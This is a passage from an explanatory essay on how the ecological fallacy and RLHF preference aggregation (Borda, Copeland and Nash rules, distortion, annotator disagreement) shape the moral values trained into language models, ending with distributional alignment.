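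Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate as people born in the United States (9.9% against 3.1%), yet states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates. Few immigrants had settled in the South, where illiteracy was most common. Someone who saw only the state percentages might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

The percentages can mislead because they don't show how many people have both characteristics. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals would be the same whether every Black resident could read or none could. About 4,000 of the 76,000 Black residents were illiterate.

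Robinson listed well-known studies of voting, crime and birth rates that relied on correlations across areas because nobody had the figures for individuals. Moral surveys collect individual answers, so their designers can avoid this problem, but a developer who keeps only the averages reintroduces it.

### How the correlations fit together

Each person's score differs from the overall mean partly because their country's mean differs from it, and partly because they differ from their country's mean. The covariance of two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, therefore splits into two parts:

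$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \sum_g w_g \operatorname{Cov}_g(X,Y) + \operatorname{Cov}(\bar X_g, \bar Y_g)$$

Here *w* is the share of all people who live in country *g*. The sum is the average covariance within countries, and the last term is the population-weighted covariance of the country means. The cross terms are zero because people's deviations from their own country's mean add up to zero.

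The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose three countries have two residents each, with these scores for loyalty and fairness on a scale from 1 to 6:

| | One resident | The other resident | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Country B | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Country C | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 5.5, 5.5 |

In each of the three countries, the more loyal of the two residents cares less about fairness, so the correlation between loyalty and fairness within each country is −1. Across the three country means, the correlation is +1. The covariance is −0.25 within each country and 2.67 between the means. These add up to 2.42 for all six people, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.83.

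All three correlations are correct, but they support different predictions. If we know that someone scored 6 on loyalty but not where they live, we can reasonably guess that they scored high on fairness. But between two people from country B, the one who scores higher on loyalty scores lower on fairness.

Robinson wrote the same relationship in terms of correlations. Rearranged, it is

$$r = \eta_X\eta_Y\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

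where *η*² is the share of a score's variance that lies between groups. In the example it is 91% for both scores, so the country means dominate. Real values are very different. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz begins *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* with the finding that values vary much more within countries than between them.

Suppose only 10% of the variance in loyalty scores and in purity scores lies between countries, and the country means correlate at 0.9. The means contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the correlation among individuals. The rest depends on how the two scores correlate within countries, so the total could be anywhere from −0.81 to 0.99.

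Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so two traits tend to correlate more strongly across group averages than across individuals. Larger groups usually increase this effect. When Robinson merged the states into regions, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.95.

Another weakness of the MFQ-2 data for this purpose is that they provide only 19 national means. Even if two scores were unrelated across countries, their means would correlate above 0.46 or below -0.46 about one time in twenty. The correlation of 0.21 between equality and proportionality is better evidence about individuals because it averages the correlations among people within each nation.

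### Measures that separate cultures but not people

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede produced the best-known description of national cultures by analysing surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. He described countries along four dimensions, including individualism and "uncertainty avoidance", but found no matching dimensions among individuals (Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues, 2010, *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*). Uncertainty avoidance, for example, combined questions about stress at work, breaking company rules and plans to stay with the company. Average answers to these questions were correlated across countries, but individual employees' answers were not.

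Schwartz, who designed a widely used survey of values, drew up separate sets of values for individuals and for countries because two values can be opposed among individuals but go together across countries. For example, people who want authority seldom put much weight on humility, but countries that value one tend to value the other, because a hierarchical society needs some people to give orders and others to accept them. This is the same reversal as in the three-country example. Not every value reverses in this way, and Fischer and colleagues treat the similarity between how values relate among individuals and how they relate across countries as a matter of degree.

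Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009) tested about 420 Americans, Britons, Germans and Japanese for "independence", roughly how much people see themselves as separate from others. In one task, people drew circles to represent themselves and their friends. On average, Americans drew their own circle 6.2 mm wider than their friends', Germans 4.5 mm and Britons 3.0 mm, while the Japanese drew them about equally wide. Other tasks measured attention, emotions, sources of happiness and explanations of behaviour. The Japanese were the least independent on every task, and the Americans were usually the most independent.

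Within each country, people who were more independent on one task, such as those who drew a larger circle, did not tend to be more independent on the others. When Kitayama and colleagues correlated the measures, 27 of the 51 correlations were positive, 24 were negative, and the average was 0.01. Unreliable measurement is probably not the reason. In a separate study, Kitayama and two colleagues gave 41 Chinese students the same tasks twice, about three weeks apart, and each measure was substantially stable.

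In 2010 Jinkyung Na and colleagues reported the same pattern from a larger set of measures. Ten measured independence, and ten measured whether people think analytically, focusing on separate objects, or holistically, focusing on context. Both sets distinguished between cultures and between social classes, but across individuals the measures in each set had negligible correlations with one another. They concluded that a measure that works for groups may not be valid for individuals.

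Individuals may still be consistent. In *Culture and personality revisited*, Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2020) again found negligible correlations in samples of 233 Americans and 433 Japanese. They then tested 485 Americans and Canadians twice, a month apart, and found that each person's pattern of results was stable. Broockman's respondents also had stable views on particular policies.

None of this research measured moral foundations, which correlate more strongly with one another. Norwegians who score high on loyalty, authority or purity tend to score high on the other two. But that evidence comes from individuals' scores, and a high average for all three in Egypt would not show that the same pattern holds among individual Egyptians.

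Kitayama and colleagues also found a problem with asking people to describe themselves. On a standard questionnaire about independence and interdependence, Americans described themselves as the most interdependent of the four groups and the Japanese as the least, which contradicted their results on the tasks. The MFQ-2 also asks people how well statements describe them. If they answer by comparing themselves with those around them, the country means may hide some of the differences between countries.

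### From many people to one person over time

Even a correlation among individuals doesn't show how any one of them would change. Norwegians with high care scores tend to have high fairness scores too, but this doesn't mean that someone who starts to care more about suffering will also start to care more about fairness.

In 2018 Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus examined how often this step is justified, using six samples in which people had answered the same questions repeatedly. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, the variance was up to four times larger within individuals than in the groups, and the average correlations within individuals clearly differed from those between people. For example, fear and avoidance were always positively correlated between people, so more fearful people avoided more. But for some individuals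 the two were unrelated over time, and a few seemed more likely to approach a situation when they feared it.

Moral views may change less from day to day than fear does, so the size of these differences may not apply to them. But the same gap in reasoning arises when a developer tries to change a model. If the developer rewards a model for giving higher care ratings, the correlation among Norwegians can't be used to predict whether the model's fairness ratings will also rise, because nobody changed anyone's care score to obtain that correlation.

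### National personas and national means

Researchers often test whether a model understands a culture by telling it to answer a questionnaire as a person from a certain country, then comparing its answers with the country's mean. Whether this rewards a national stereotype depends on how they do the comparison. If *y* is one of the model's answers and *μ* is the country's mean, the expected squared distance between them is

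$$E\left[(y-\mu)^2\right] = \left(E[y]-\mu\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y)$$

If a benchmark scores each answer separately by its squared distance from the group's mean, variation always makes the average score worse. Suppose Egyptians' loyalty scores have a mean of 4.42 and a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Real Egyptians would have an average squared distance of 0.49, while a model that always answered 4.42 would have a distance of zero. Training a model on this score would teach it to give the same answer every time it responds as an Egyptian.

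If the benchmark averages the model's answers before comparing them, the variance term disappears. The model then gets the same score whether it simulates a thousand different Egyptians or one typical Egyptian a thousand times, as long as the average answer is the same. Such a benchmark is less harmful as a training goal, but it still provides no evidence that the model can represent an Egyptian who disagrees with most others.

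The comparison would be more informative if it included how close residents are to their own country's profile. *Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) measures how close an individual is to the aggregate of their society, and notes that members of a culture share its beliefs and values to different degrees.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked whether models represent diverse human values or merely average across them. Small and large versions of three openly available model families, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, answered the MFQ-2 fifty times for each of 19 countries. The prompt contained little more than the task and the country. The human means differ most between countries on authority, loyalty and purity. Llama 3.1 8B's answers differed much less between countries than the human means did, especially on authority and loyalty. Mistral 7B's answers varied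 more than Llama's but were systematically too high or too low for all countries.

Münker also tested, for each of the 36 questions, whether changing the country made a statistically significant difference.

| | Questions on which the country made a significant difference | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2 of 36 | 3.487 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 of 36 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 of 36 | 0.817 |

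Two significant results out of 36 is about what chance would produce, so Mistral 7B barely distinguished between the countries. Qwen2.5 7B clearly distinguished between them and was also the closest to the human answers overall. Münker's general conclusion that models flatten moral diversity is therefore too strong for this model. Larger models weren't reliably closer to the human answers. The largest Mistral model was far closer than the small one (1.036), but the large Qwen model was further away than the small one (1.143).

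The distances are best used only to rank the models. They can't be average gaps per rating, because the distance for a Llama model answering as Japanese people is 4.335, and two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4. Münker also lists liberty as one of the six foundations, but the MFQ-2 doesn't measure liberty. All the models are now outdated.

Münker's study measures variation between countries. Llama 3.1 8B portrayed the average Japanese person and the average Egyptian as too similar, but the study doesn't show whether the model also portrayed Egyptians as too similar to each other. The fifty repeated answers can't settle this, because their variation comes from randomness in text generation, not from telling the model to play fifty different people.

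An earlier experiment did vary the people within each country. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, play men and women of six ages from eight countries. They asked each character fifty times about its fundamental beliefs and aspirations. They had another model rate how traditional or secular the answers were, and compared the ratings with responses to the World Values Survey, which covers about a hundred countries.

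The model's answers generally varied less than those of real respondents. This may be partly because the experimenters limited the model to its more probable words, which reduces variety. People also answered set questions while the model wrote freely, so the variation in their answers isn't strictly comparable.

The results for individual countries are more useful here. Benkler and colleagues measured how far the model's scores were from the survey's, and how much of the variation between age and sex groups within a country the model's scores explained.

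| | Typical error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 1% |
| United States | 0.62 | 80% |
| Czech Republic | 1.78 | 57% |
| Japan | 2.18 | 8% |

The model's error for Nigeria was the second-smallest of the eight countries, but its scores explained almost none of the differences between groups of Nigerians. Its error for the Czech Republic was the second-largest, but its scores explained more than half of the differences between groups of Czechs. A test that used only the national mean would have favoured the Nigerian characters over the Czech ones.

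Even the high percentages don't prove that the model got the differences right, because they measure the strength of a relationship, not its direction. The model made older characters more traditional, whereas older survey respondents were slightly more secular. But the survey trend may result from pooling the countries. Japanese and German respondents are more secular than Nigerian ones and probably older on average, so pooling could make older people look more secular even if they were more traditional than younger people in every country. Comparing age groups within each country would show whether the model or the pooled trend was misleading.

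More detailed prompts can produce more varied characters. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) generated 93,312 characters, one for every combination of ten traits such as religiosity, trust and national pride. They placed the characters on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries from traditional to secular and from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The characters covered a much larger area than the countries do, which is to be expected because a country's position is the average of its residents' positions. But every combination got one character, however rare it is among real people, so the spread shows that a model can play many kinds of people, but not how many of each kind a country contains.

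### When the group is the right level

Averages are the right evidence for many questions about groups. A country's murder rate is a valid measure of the country even though it describes no individual resident. But Robinson's paper led many researchers to distrust any study that compared groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the resulting belief that associations among individuals are inherently more truthful than associations among groups.

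Subramanian, Jones and colleagues reanalysed the 1930 census in *Revisiting Robinson* (2009) and found that individual data alone are also misleading. Illiteracy varied substantially between states even after they accounted for race and foreign birth. It was higher in states whose laws segregated education, among both white and Black people, though the effect was strongest for Black people. When they included differences between states in their models, the associations between illiteracy and individuals' race or birthplace weakened considerably. They call ignoring people's surroundings in this way the "individualistic fallacy".

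Robinson's objection to inferring individual behavior from group data still holds after the reanalysis. In a report from Harvard Medical School, Subramanian calls Robinson's calculations "flawless", and the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh says that people overinterpreted them. Firebaugh gives the example of the 1968 presidential election, when the segregationist George Wallace did better in areas with more Black residents. Black people were less likely than others to vote for him, so other voters in those areas must have supported him more than they did elsewhere. The area figures are misleading about how Black people voted, but individual figures that left out the area would miss this difference among white voters.

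Moral answers may depend on people's surroundings in the same way. Someone may rate respect for authority highly because the local police are honest, and rate it lower after moving to a place where the police take bribes. A difference between two countries' average ratings can then reflect different institutions, even if people in both countries would respond alike to the same institutions. A developer who copied those averages into a model would mistake a response to local conditions for a basic moral value.

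Critics of the map of cultural values object that the answers behind its country-level measures aren't correlated in the same way among individuals in every country. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who created the map, argued in 2016 that a measure of countries should be judged by whether it is related to other features of countries, such as democracy, in the way a theory predicts. That standard is reasonable for explaining why some countries are democratic, but meeting it doesn't show that the map describes individuals well. In Greco and colleagues' reconstruction of the map, its two dimensions account for only 39% of the variation in individuals' answers to the ten questions it is based on.

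Schwartz defines a society's culture as a system of norms that underlies its institutions and is external to individuals. On this view, values can describe a culture even if few of its members share them. A model trained towards those values would follow the norms behind the society's institutions, which may be a defensible aim, rather than the moral outlook of a typical resident.

### From a survey mean to a moral target

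We can infer something about individuals from a mean close to the end of a scale. Egypt's mean loyalty score was 4.42 out of 5, so at least 71% of the respondents must have scored above 3. If more than 29% had scored 3 or lower, the mean would have been below 4.42 even if everyone else had scored 5. We can infer much less from Japan's mean of 2.66. Although it is unlikely, up to 55% of the Japanese respondents could have scored 4 or higher if the rest had scored close to 1.

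If a developer knows only a user's country, the country's mean is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. But if 10% of the variance lies between countries, using the country's mean instead of the overall mean reduces the typical error by only about 5%. Assuming that Egyptian users have the average Egyptian's values will be slightly more accurate than ignoring their nationality, but still wrong about most of them.

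Which other inferences are sound depends on whether the target is for a population or a person:

| Inference from country means | Sound? |
|---|---|
| Egyptians give loyalty more weight on average than Japanese people do | Yes, if the scores are comparable |
| A single setting for all Egyptian users should be near their mean | Only if squared distance measures what matters |
| A model that matches Egypt's mean profile has the values of a typical Egyptian | No, this requires individual profiles |
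| An Egyptian who cares more about loyalty than her neighbours also cares more about purity | No, this requires correlations among Egyptians |
| Making a model more loyal will make it care more about purity | No, this requires an experiment on the model |

The fourth inference matters for personalised chatbots, which learn about users gradually. Suppose a chatbot learns that a user from country B in the example scored 4 on loyalty. Using the pattern across countries, it would predict that she also scored 4 on fairness. Using the pattern within her country, it would correctly predict 3. If it ignored her loyalty score and predicted the national mean of 3.5, it would still be closer than if it used the pattern across countries.

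## The averaging inside training on human preferences

Developers can train a model towards an aggregate of people's moral views without calculating a survey mean. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons. Where people disagree, the fitting procedure determines whose preferences prevail. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use RLHF.

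### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. Annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers collect many such choices from different annotators on different prompts.

They then train a *reward model*, which gives each response a single number, its reward. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. The rewards *r* are supposed to predict the annotators' choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

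$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If two responses have the same reward, the formula predicts that annotators will choose each one half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that they will choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

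Finally, they train the language model to write responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where *π*_base is the original model and *β* sets how strongly training favours high rewards.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes sense if everyone has the same preferences and sometimes makes mistakes. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, the formula treats them like a single person who picks it 60% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The imaginary voters in Noothigattu and colleagues' system for self-driving cars were much like this user. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that skips the separate reward model, also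 treats annotators as one mythical user, and Gölz and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent.

### Why rewards follow the Borda score

The mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule in the eighteenth century that turns out to describe what the reward model does with disagreement. A response's *Borda score* is how often people prefer it to another response drawn at random, averaged over everyone:

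$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

With unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can give each response any number, the rewards rank responses exactly by their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the fit is as good as possible, a small change to the reward of any response *y* can't improve it, so the derivative of the fitting error is zero. This gives

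$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = B(y)$$

The left side is how often the reward model predicts that *y* will win, and the right side is how often it actually wins. Raising *r*(*y*) always raises the left side, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether assisted dying is wrong. The chatbot could say it is permissible (X), set out both sides (Y), decline to discuss it (W), or say it is wrong (Z). Fifty people rank these responses X, Y, W, Z, and fifty rank them Z, Y, W, X.

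| | Against X | Against Y | Against W | Against Z | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (permissible) | – | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Y (both sides) | 50% | – | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0.53 |
| W (declines) | 50% | 0% | – | 50% | 33% | −0.53 |
| Z (wrong) | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | 50% | 0 |

Y gets the highest reward although it is nobody's first choice. With these rewards, the formula predicts that Y beats X 63% of the time and W 74% of the time, but the true figures are 50% and 100%. The fitting only requires the average of the formula's three predictions for Y to be correct, and it is.

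Training can then make the model almost certain to give a response that has only a modest lead. If the original model gave each response a quarter of the time, the trained model gives Y 40% of the time when *β* = 1 and 99% of the time when *β* = 10.

In another case, an employee asks for help writing a false excuse for missing work. The chatbot can refuse (A), write the excuse with a warning about getting caught (B), or write it without comment (C). Of 100 people, 51 rank the responses A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each alternative 51 to 49, so its Borda score is 51%. Everyone prefers B to C, so B's score is (49 + 100)/2 = 74.5%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although a majority ranks A first.

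If the developers leave C out, A wins 51 to 49, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Fitting rewards avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping the condition that a comparison between two options depends only on what people think of those two.

When a prompt has only two possible responses, the majority's choice has the higher Borda score. So if developers turned the three questions about the woman's lie into prompts, the answers with the highest rewards would contradict each other, as the majority answers did.

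### Compromise or blandness

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broad acceptability over deep support. In the false excuse example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 49 people rank A last. A chatbot that must behave the same way for all users arguably should avoid the response that nearly half of them like least. In the assisted dying example, both sides can accept Y, but half the people rank X last and the other half rank Z last.

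Critics of the rule object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Whether Y is a good compromise depends on how much people like it, which rankings don't show. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, so that X and Z are each worth 0.5 on average. Y is better than both if everyone values it at 0.9 and worse than both if everyone values it at 0.1, but the rankings are the same in both cases, so Y gets the highest reward either way.

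Y, the even-handed answer, leads because everyone prefers it to W, the refusal to discuss the matter. Y only ties with X and Z, and without W all three would tie at 50%. An even-handed answer may well be the best one to a contested moral question, but that isn't why Y leads here.

### Preferences of different strengths

Rewards can also go wrong when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from reading about it and the other 20% gain 50, mentioning it benefits users by 9.2 units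 on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the users' income *hidden context*, a term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, including values, moods and different readings of the instructions. They proved that the rewards still rank responses by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the grant matters far more to some people than to others. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

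Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average utility could be lost. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average that people get from the trained model. They assume that everyone values each response between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses with probabilities given by a Bradley-Terry formula applied to their values times a number *η*. With *η* = 5, people choose a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0 more than 99% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, they choose the response they value more 62% of the time.

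Suppose 20% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With *η* = 5, every comparison splits about 50-50, as if nobody had a preference. But the minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.20, while each of the others has 0.08. The comparisons miss this difference because, although the minority cares ten times as much as the majority, each person's probability of choosing their favourite can't exceed 100%.

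If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 for *η* = 5. The Borda rule guarantees at most the square of this, about 6.4. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much typical users lose.

The penalty for moving away from the original model can greatly increase the worst-case distortion. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, annotators mostly compare responses with one that the original model hardly ever writes. The rewards fit those comparisons well but poorly fit the comparison between the two responses the model can realistically choose from. The resulting distortion grows exponentially with *η*.

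In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the original model writes. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and found that without the mismatch, this version's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. So disagreement alone doesn't make RLHF much worse than other methods at serving people on average, though a high average can still leave a minority badly off.

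Collecting more comparisons from each annotator would help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people in the population.

### Majority labels

Some developers collect several judgments on the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's answers as noise. The rewards then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the false excuse example, refusing is the first choice of 51 people and the last choice of the other 49. It beats both alternatives, so the chatbot refuses, just as it would if all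 100 people preferred refusing.

Majority labels don't help when preferences form a cycle, as they did over the user's secret job search. Refusing, revealing and lying each beat one of the other two, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie. The Borda rule uses the sizes of the majorities and gives revealing 55%, refusing 52.5% and lying 42.5%. A chatbot trained on the raw comparisons would therefore learn to reveal the secret, although 65% of people prefer refusing to revealing.

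Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that developers usually have only one annotator judge each comparison. Each pair in the data then has a clear winner, and the reward model gives the highest reward to a response that beats all the others, if there is one. Xiao and colleagues think this explains why RLHF works well even though in theory it can override majorities.

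But a single annotator may disagree with the majority. If a different random person judges each pair of responses to the request for a false excuse, A beats both alternatives in the data only 26% of the time (0.51 × 0.51). B beats both 49% of the time, and the three choices form a cycle in the remaining 25% of cases. The reward model can therefore fit the data accurately and still miss what most people prefer. If it generalises across many similar prompts, it in effect pools their labels, which probably brings it back towards the Borda rule.

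### Near-duplicate responses

Annotators usually compare responses from language models, which often write the same answer in several ways. Under the Borda rule, these near-duplicates can change the winner. In the assisted dying example, suppose that V, a slightly clumsier version of X, replaces W. The first fifty people now rank the responses X, V, Y, Z, and the others rank them Z, Y, X, V. Everyone prefers X to V, so X's Borda score rises to 67% while Y's falls to 50%. The chatbot now learns to call assisted dying permissible because one side's answer appeared twice.

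In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that standard reward fitting has this weakness even when the duplicates are arbitrarily similar. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, so two near-duplicates together get roughly the weight that one would have had alone. This requires a measure of similarity between responses, and a measure that treated "this is wrong" and "this is not wrong" as near-duplicates would merge opposite moral views.

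Procaccia and colleagues also tested the problem with trained reward models and a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance descriptions got the highest average reward at first, but art descriptions did after the researchers added near-duplicates. When they applied their weights, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the rewards. They caution that the test doesn't show how often duplicates matter in practice.

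### Learning without a single score

A single score per response can't represent a cycle, because no response can have a higher reward than itself. *Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by training the model directly on predictions of which of two responses people would prefer. The goal is a model whose responses do as well as possible against those of its toughest rival:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

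In practice, developers work toward this goal by having the model compete against versions of itself. For a single prompt, and without the penalty for departing from the original model, the result is a *maximal lottery*, which assigns probabilities to the possible responses so that no alternative would beat it more than half the time on average.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that such a solution always exists, whereas the Copeland rule often fails to produce a single winner. The solution also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison, and Gölz and colleagues proved that this remains true with the penalty. Exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-duplicates can.

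For the secret job search, the maximal lottery is to refuse 50% of the time, lie 30% of the time and reveal the secret 20% of the time. No other policy beats this mixture on average. But a colleague who asked repeatedly would probably learn the secret, and the chatbot would sometimes lie although 75% of people require it to be honest. Each answer has supporters, but hardly anyone would want a chatbot that picks among them at random.

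The method doesn't protect minorities either. If one response beats every other by even a narrow majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so the chatbot would refuse every request for a false excuse.

### From the theorems to trained models

The Borda theorem describes an ideal case. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons for any one response and must also score responses that nobody has compared. It uses the same parameters to compute every score, so a change that improves one score affects others. In an election, by contrast, voters usually choose from a fixed list of candidates. Dai and Fleisig examined how such differences affect theorems about voting in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024).

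Sharing parameters can even break the Borda rule's guarantee that a response everyone prefers to another will rank above it. For example, if annotators usually prefer longer responses, a reward model that registers only length will give longer responses higher rewards, even in a pair where everyone prefers the shorter one. Real reward models register far more than length, but Halpern and colleagues report proofs that several kinds of reward model can also rank two responses in the opposite order to everyone's preference.

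Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory in an artificial setting, where the learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores and differed from average utility. They then trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot), and how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

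| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Every annotator applied one of two standards, but the reward model trained on both halves of the data ended up between them. This is the best direct evidence that a single score blends conflicting judgments in practice. But the conflict came from different instructions rather than different moral views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models from 2023, not finished chatbots.

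To address this, they had the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the preference for harmful responses to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while agreement about helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. Scoring this way penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by another, so a developer who uses it is choosing caution over averaging.

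### How much annotators disagree

If annotators nearly always agreed, the choice between these methods would hardly matter. When everyone prefers the same response, the Borda rule, the Copeland rule and Nash learning all select it. Annotators probably do agree on many requests with a clearly correct answer, such as arithmetic problems.

Agreement is lower on questions of safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the language models it compared as annotators gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the examples in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety judgments. Earlier research found that people disagree more than models do on such tasks, so a second group of human annotators might well have changed 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) also reports large disagreements between groups of annotators about individual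 items. Leaderboards with few models can hide these disagreements.

Some of this disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Two people with identical values could therefore disagree about a third of the time. The sample is small and the comparisons concerned how chatbots use what they remember about users, so the figure may differ for moral questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more radically that annotators often form a preference on the spot, in which case there may be no settled view to aggregate.

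But most disagreements between annotators seem to have causes other than noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted them by source and attributed most to factors such as unclear requests and differences in response style. These aren't moral disagreements, but they aren't random errors either, so collecting more annotations won't cancel them out. Standard reward models failed to account for them.

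Some developers still treat disagreement as error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference and estimates how reliably each annotator identifies it. That makes sense if some annotators are careless. But if the question is whether it is permissible to lie to prevent serious harm, an annotator who consistently objects could look unreliable merely for being in the minority, and their judgments would then get less weight.

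The same paper notes that annotators disagree especially often about controversial or subjective topics. A high overall agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that aggregation rarely matters for moral questions. If annotators agree on 85% of all comparisons, comparisons involving moral questions may still make up much of the other 15%.

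## Matching the whole distribution of human answers

Survey averages, majority labels and reward scores all turn people's different answers into a single best one. *Distributional alignment* is an attempt to keep the differences. A model is distributionally aligned with a population if it gives each answer as often as the population does. If 70% of people say that a lie is permissible and 30% say it isn't, the model should call it permissible in 70% of its replies. In the notation of *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the goal is

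$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and the right side is the share of people in group *g* who give it. Researchers distinguish this goal from presenting a range of views in one response and from adopting a particular view on request.

A model that matched the whole distribution of human answers would only give answers that some people give, which matching the average can't guarantee. But it could still give a set of answers that no one person holds, depending on how developers do the matching.

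### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Two measures are common. *Total variation distance* adds up the differences between the two shares for each answer and halves the result:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k)-Q(k)|$$

This is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein distance*, also called earth mover's distance, takes account of how far they would have to move. If the answers are in order and one step apart, it is

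$$W(P,Q) = \sum_k |F_P(k)-F_Q(k)|$$

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at or below *k*.

The nine people who rated the girl with the car on the five-option scale from 0 to 4 split 33%, 11%, 0%, 11% and 44%. A model that answers 0 half the time and 4 half the time differs from them by 17, 11, 0, 11 and 6 percentage points. These differences add up to about 44 points, and the total variation distance is half of that, or 0.22. The Wasserstein distance uses the shares at or below 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 33%, 44%, 44% and 56% for the people and 50% each time for the model. The gaps between these shares add up to a distance of 0.33 steps. The table compares this model with some others.

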